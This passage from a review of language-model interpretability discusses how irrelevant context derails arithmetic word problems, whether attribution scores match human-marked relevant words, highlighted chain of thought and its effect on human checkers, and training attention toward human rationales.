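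Only 6% of the problems were solved correctly whichever sentence was added, but that is a very strict test. The sample had about 40 versions of each problem. Even a model that got 99% of the versions right, with its errors spread at random, would solve every version of only about two thirds of the problems.

An irrelevant fact can also cause a mistake even when the model doesn't use it in the calculation. In one question, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so she spends $48 a year. After the researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, the model multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the 10, but it no longer accounted for each bar lasting two months.

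Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote additions that look more relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across all the problems, such additions lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview and from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o.

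However, some of the additions are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why it is there. School problems rarely include useless facts, so it is often sensible to use every fact.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built artificial problems with precisely controlled irrelevant facts. These facts affected both the steps the models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractions made models harder to distract, even on problems unlike those in training.

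### Extra text, extra numbers or a misleading meaning

An added sentence makes a problem longer, usually introduces a number and may suggest a wrong calculation. Qu and Gomes separated these three effects. They wrote new misleading additions with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then made two neutral versions of similar length. One kept the numbers from the misleading text but gave them no role in a calculation, and the other had no digits. With written reasoning, accuracy was:

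| Added text | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, with the same numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Misleading | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Longer text alone made almost no difference. The extra numbers hurt performance somewhat, but the misleading meaning hurt it much more. Qwen-2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Much longer additions may hurt performance by themselves. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a test in which long descriptions of irrelevant context lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 93% to 80%.

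The three models in the table and text date from 2024, although the study is from 2026. No 2026 study appears to report such controlled tests on the strongest current models. The closest evidence is from 2025, when Strohmaier and colleagues found that recent models still had trouble with problems whose setting is unrealistic or makes no sense. In a classic example, a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the solver must give the captain's age. Both numbers are irrelevant, and the right response is that the problem has no answer.

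A model that answers 36 may have added the numbers without considering the question, or it may have considered the question and still given a number because the problem looks like a school exercise. In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated an age from the numbers. Strohmaier and colleagues note that pupils may do this even when they know the answer makes no sense. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by saying in advance that some of the problems have no answer.

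### The problem of unnatural text

The main objection to deletion is that it creates unnatural text. If the model's answer changes after someone deletes "three", the broken sentence may be the cause rather than the missing number.

One response is to delete the same number of unmarked words and compare how often the answer changes. If it changes much more often when the marked words are deleted, broken text alone is less likely to explain the changes. But the comparison is fair only if both deletions damage the sentence equally, and removing "the" usually harms the grammar less than removing "times".

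Replacement avoids most of the problem because the new text can be as natural as the old. Shi and colleagues checked that all their added sentences were acceptable English, and Patel and colleagues had an outside volunteer check the grammar and logic of every SVAMP problem. The researcher can also predict the new answer. Odd wording might make a model fail the cookie problem, but it would rarely make the model answer exactly 25. If the model gives 25 for "four", 30 for "five" and 35 for "six", it is almost certainly using the number.

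Another way to avoid unnatural text is to change the model's internal representations. Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama-3.3-70B solved with neutral added text but failed with misleading added text. While the model processed the misleading version, they replaced its representation of the problem at one layer with the representation from the neutral version. This fully restored the probability of the correct answer up to about layer 22 of 80, but had almost no effect by layer 36. They concluded that the model had chosen the wrong operations between those layers.

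They then doubled the output of 134 attention heads that tended to steer the model away from the misleading text, and the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed. But doubling the output of a similar number of random heads outside these layers also fixed 19%. An unusual internal state can change answers by itself, just as unusual text can, so these experiments need control conditions too.

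Commonsense questions are harder to change because the new answer can't be calculated. If a researcher removes the negation from the cake question, a model that uses the negation should no longer choose the bakery. But that leaves two reasonable answers, the oven and the grocery store. The researcher would need to ask people which they prefer, or replace one of the options, before marking the model's answer right or wrong.

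## What a match or a mismatch shows

Suppose the tokens people marked in a question get low saliency scores. A researcher might conclude that the model neglects words it needs. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The answer depends on the listed tokens.
2. The scores reflect what the model uses.
3. The listed tokens score low compared with the other tokens.

If any of these is false, the mismatch may have nothing to do with how the model reads the question.

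### How each premise can fail

The list may contain a mistake or an unnecessary word, such as the "3" in the problem about Jen's trip. The model may also have a valid method that doesn't need a marked word. For example, the shorter solution to the problem about Ginger and Amy's sweets doesn't use the marked "100".

People can also be wrong about which words they relied on. According to psychological research cited in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), people may have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and they can give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome. This matters more in commonsense questions than in arithmetic, where anyone can recalculate to see whether a word affects the answer.

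The second premise fails when a method gives a low score to a token that the answer depends on. Gradients do this when a text states a fact twice, or when a token's influence passes through the written reasoning. Madsen and colleagues propose a definition of faithfulness that makes the premise testable. Scores are faithful, for a chosen set of changes to the input, if they predict the effects of those changes within a stated margin $\xi$:

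$$\left| \text{predicted effect} - \text{observed effect} \right| \le \xi$$

Training must also have prepared the model for the changed inputs. Gradient methods fail by this definition because a gradient describes the model's response to a tiny change, while people usually want to know what happens when a whole word changes.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how the scores are compared. The listed tokens' average score can fall while their share of the total rises, as in the earlier two-prompt example.

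Even when the list is right and the scores are informative, a low score may be weak evidence of neglect. Let $p$ be the share of listed tokens that the model neglects, $a$ the chance that a neglected token scores low, and $b$ the chance that a token the model uses scores low. Then

$$P(\text{neglected} \mid \text{low score}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.4. If a weak model neglects half of the listed tokens, about 67% of the low-scoring ones are neglected. If a stronger model neglects only a tenth, about 18% of the low-scoring ones are neglected. A mismatch is therefore more likely to come from the scores when the model is better.

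### Separating a bad list, a bad score and a bad model

Changing the question can show which premise is false. In the farm problem, 60 animals include twice as many chickens as cows, so they have 160 legs. Suppose a model answers 160, but "twice" and "together", both on the list, score low. Replacing "twice" with "three times" changes the correct answer to 150, because 45 chickens and 15 cows have 90 + 60 legs.

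| Change | Right answer | Model's answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "all together" | 160 | 160 | The list, because "together" is unnecessary |
| "twice" becomes "three times" | 150 | 150 | The score, because the model uses the word |
| "twice" becomes "three times" | 150 | 160 | The model, because it neglects the word |
| "twice" becomes "three times" | 150 | Another number | Unclear |

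In the last case, the model reacted to the change but may have made an arithmetic mistake. The researcher can check this by giving the model only 45 × 2 + 15 × 4 to compute, or by trying other replacements.

### Neglected words in real errors

Tan and colleagues looked for neglected words in errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, agentic tool use, mathematics and programming. For each error, they found the first wrong token and a replacement that would have put the model back on course. They then used AttnLRP to score how much each input token pushed the model towards the wrong token or the replacement.

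Two of the researchers examined the scores and sorted the errors. They classed an error as underweighting relevant tokens if words that should have prevented it had too little influence, and as overweighting irrelevant tokens if misleading or uninformative words had too much. When they found no clue in the input scores, they traced the scores through the model's layers.

Among the errors that could be explained, underweighting relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. Of 20 instruction-following errors by Qwen3-0.6B, 70% showed only underweighting, 5% showed only overweighting, and 25% showed both. For example, when Qwen3-0.6B broke the rule against commas in the Shakespearean travel plan, the word "commas" had not counted against the comma, though it did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

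Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. The two researchers' first comparison of their pattern labels covered 18 of 21 instruction-following errors but only 5 of 16 mathematical ones. In one mathematical error, most of the preference for the wrong token came from the marker at the start of the text, and very little from the reasoning.

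The sample probably makes errors look easier to explain than they are. Tan and colleagues kept only 17% to 41% of the errors on each benchmark. They dropped most of the others because they could not find a single replacement token that would have led to a correct answer. Errors that build up over several steps probably have no such token.

The researchers also judged which tokens were underweighted while looking at the scores and knowing that the model had made a mistake. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they did not list the relevant tokens in advance. At first, they agreed on the pattern in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 83% of 24 programming errors.

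A more basic difficulty is that almost any error involves some form of underweighting. Suppose the tokens that favour the right choice contribute 4 points and those that favour the wrong choice contribute 6. The right tokens may be too weak or the wrong ones too strong, and the scores alone don't show which. In one case, a model had repeated the user's request as instructed and should then have begun its answer with an opening double bracket. Instead it wrote "First", as if to repeat the request's next sentence. The bracket tokens in the prompt strongly favoured the right choice, but the model still preferred "First" by a wide margin.

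Results from larger models give some support to the diagnosis. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B corrected most of the smallest model's instruction-following errors. In the corrected cases, the scores of the instruction's words shifted towards favouring the right token, while in the uncorrected cases they hardly changed. But some shift was inevitable in the corrected cases, because AttnLRP roughly divides up the model's overall preference, which had changed. In a stricter test, other people would list the relevant tokens in advance, and the judges would see errors mixed with correct answers without knowing which were which.

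### The inference from a match

When the listed tokens score high, a researcher might conclude that the model solved the problem by relying on the right words. This assumes that the list and the scores are right. It also assumes that the model combined the words correctly, which the researcher can't tell from the size of the scores.

In the problem about Mark's trees, he has 12 and plants 13 more. One model might add the numbers and another might subtract the first from the second:

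$$f_{\text{add}} = x_1 + x_2 \qquad f_{\text{sub}} = x_2 - x_1$$

The gradients are (1, 1) for addition and (−1, 1) for subtraction. Gradient times input gives (12, 13) and (−12, 13). The L1 norm and the mean absolute score drop the signs, so the two models look identical. Both match a list of "12" and "13" perfectly, even though one answers 25 and the other answers 1.

Numbers also tend to attract attention whatever the model does with them. *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention* (2026) measured attention weights on 200 problems from GSM8K and SVAMP. Both the large model and the small one trained on worked solutions gave the numbers in the question more attention, on average, than other tokens. The researchers conclude that numbers are critical to mathematical reasoning. But if people marked mostly numbers as relevant,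 their list would match this attention even if the model chose the wrong operation, so the match is weak evidence that the model understood the problem.

### Highlights that people find convincing

In *HoT* (highlighted chain of thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then tag the phrases in their answers that refer to those facts. Software displays the tags as coloured highlights. To create examples, the researchers tagged 15 questions by hand, choosing phrases without which the question could not be answered. GPT-4o then used these to tag eight examples for each task. The model therefore chooses what to highlight in new questions, guided by a human standard of necessity.

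Compared with ordinary chain of thought, the method raised accuracy on four sets of arithmetic problems by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five models. The gain was larger on puzzles and mathematics problems with an unusual extra condition, where it averaged about 9 points for four models. (Nguyen and colleagues report 11.4, but one of the averages behind that figure should be 50.0 instead of 40.5.)

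Highlighting the right facts explains only part of the improvement over ordinary chain of thought. On 17 tasks, two Gemini models averaged 85.4% with ordinary chain of thought, 85.9% when they also repeated the question, and 87.2% with highlights. In another test, the researchers moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases but left the tags in the questions unchanged. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points but was still 1.2 points higher than with ordinary chain of thought.

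The tags also unexpectedly reduced attention to the key facts. In the last layer of two Llama models, the facts' share of attention fell from 2.8% without tags to 2.3% with them, while the tags themselves received 4.5%. A researcher who measured only attention to the facts would conclude that the models were using them less, but highlighting them improved both models' accuracy on most tasks.

A model can also highlight all the right facts and still give a wrong answer. In one problem, Arash has ¥90 towards a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted these facts and calculated the club's share as ¥84, but then subtracted only Arash's ¥90 and answered that he was ¥330 short. The correct answer is 420 − 84 − 90 = ¥246, but people who checked the model's answer accepted it.

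The researchers tested how highlights affect people's judgement by having 63 students check answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct judgement when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
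| Correct judgement when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students worked faster and accepted more of the right answers, but also more of the wrong ones. Whether they do better overall depends on how often the model is right. If $M$ is the share of right answers, and $H_c$ and $H_i$ are the students' accuracy on right and wrong answers, their overall accuracy is

$$P = M H_c + (1 - M) H_i$$

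With these figures, highlights improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, students would make fewer mistakes overall with highlights, but they would catch 55 out of every 100 wrong answers from the model instead of 72.

The way the researchers handled time limits may have exaggerated the effect. If a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student as judging the answer "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would raise their score on wrong answers and lower it on right ones, as in the table. Accuracy also varied widely between students.

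### The case for and against human lists

Human lists are a useful reference because people can make them before seeing any scores. They can also reveal when a model is using a shortcut. Kamp and colleagues give the example of a model that is supposed to recognise arguments but learns the vocabulary of particular topics. People mark the words that make the argument, so high scores on unmarked topic words would suggest that the model is relying on the topic.

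Comparing the words people marked with the model's attributions can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut uses words that people did not mark, so the comparison would probably have missed the small model that multiplied whenever it saw "every".

The main objection to judging explanations by their agreement with human annotations is that this rewards plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. For example, if a model classified film reviews by their punctuation, an attribution method that always highlighted words such as "wonderful" would hide the fault.

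The words that inform a model may also differ from those that inform a person. These objections count against using agreement to decide which attribution method is best. They count less against using a list to find suspicious cases, provided the researcher then checks those cases by changing the question.

### Training models towards human marks

If a match with human marks made a model better, then training it to match them should help. The usual method adds a penalty to training:

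$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{marks}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises differences between the model's attribution scores and the human marks, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In most studies, the attribution scores are attention weights, because they are easy to adjust during training.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) aligned one attention head of BERT with the words people marked. Their model scored 0.539 on an agreement measure that counts overlaps of more than half, compared with 0.222 for the best of the other models they tested. Accuracy barely changed, at 69.6% compared with 69.0% for ordinary BERT. Removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary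 BERT. The model's attention matched people's marks much better, but this removal test gave no sign that its answers depended more on the highlighted words. The highlighted words alone supported the answer somewhat better than before. The model was worse than ordinary BERT at telling toxic posts from harmless ones when both mentioned an identity group.

Attention can change without the model relying on different words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* tested this by training film-review classifiers to make their top-layer attention match the words people marked. Agreement between that attention and the human marks rose from 35.6 to 78.6, measured as the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance. Agreement between the marks and attributions from DecompX, a method that covers the whole model, went from 58.5 to 58.4. The top layer seemed to use the marked words,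 while the lower layers changed little.

The researchers then forced a closer match using attention combined across all layers. This time, agreement measured with DecompX rose to 76.9, so the model probably did rely more on the marked words. But its F1 score on four collections of reviews from other sources fell by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. Training only the top layer had slightly improved average results on those collections, so greater reliance on the marked words does not explain that improvement.

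Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, suggest another explanation. They trained BERT and a later model, DeBERTa, to attend either to human-marked words or to the same number of random words, mostly unmarked ones. The random words often improved results just as much. They think both kinds of training add noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training examples. When they shuffled the labels so that a model could fit them only by memorising, the ordinary models began to memorise them, but the models given either kind of attention training did not.

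Human marks had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. The researchers altered the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that sentences in positive reviews ended with exclamation marks and those in negative reviews ended with question marks. They then tested the models on reviews with normal punctuation and on reviews with the two marks swapped. The table gives F1 scores for one version of the penalty for each model.

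| Model and share of reviews altered | Test punctuation | No penalty | Random words | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | Swapped | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| BERT, 75% | Normal | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | Swapped | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | Swapped | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The random words never included the exclamation and question marks, so avoiding this punctuation can't by itself explain the advantage of human annotations. But training on human annotations gave only limited protection. With 75% of the reviews altered, BERT still scored only 0.01 on swapped punctuation. Some other versions of the penalty helped much less.

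On ordinary data, the benefits depend on the task and the model. Kamp and colleagues tried attention training in 14 settings and found average gains in six to eight of them, depending on the model. Most of these gains were consistent across repeated runs for BERT, but none were for GPT-Neo. The largest gain they highlight is a 14% rise in BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments on new topics. The sufficiency of the marks did not reliably predict whether training on them helped. On hate speech, using every word that any annotator marked mostly worked better than using only the words that all of them marked, so disputed words can still be useful.

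Agreement can also rise without training on human marks. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) compared models trained on medical reports. With one of two attention mechanisms, adding more ordinary labelled reports raised the overlap with human marks about as much as adding the marks did, but it helped less with the other mechanism.

All these studies used classification tasks, and most used small models, so they don't show whether training on human marks would help with word problems. The closest evidence on reasoning comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 3,187 answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, with or without highlights. On five new sets of reasoning questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.9% after training on highlighted answers, 16.7% after training on plain ones and 21.3% without either kind of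 training. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 27.0%, 19.2% and 15.1%. But the highlighted answers also repeated the question, and the researchers did not train a model on answers that repeated it without highlights, so some of the gain may come from the repetition.
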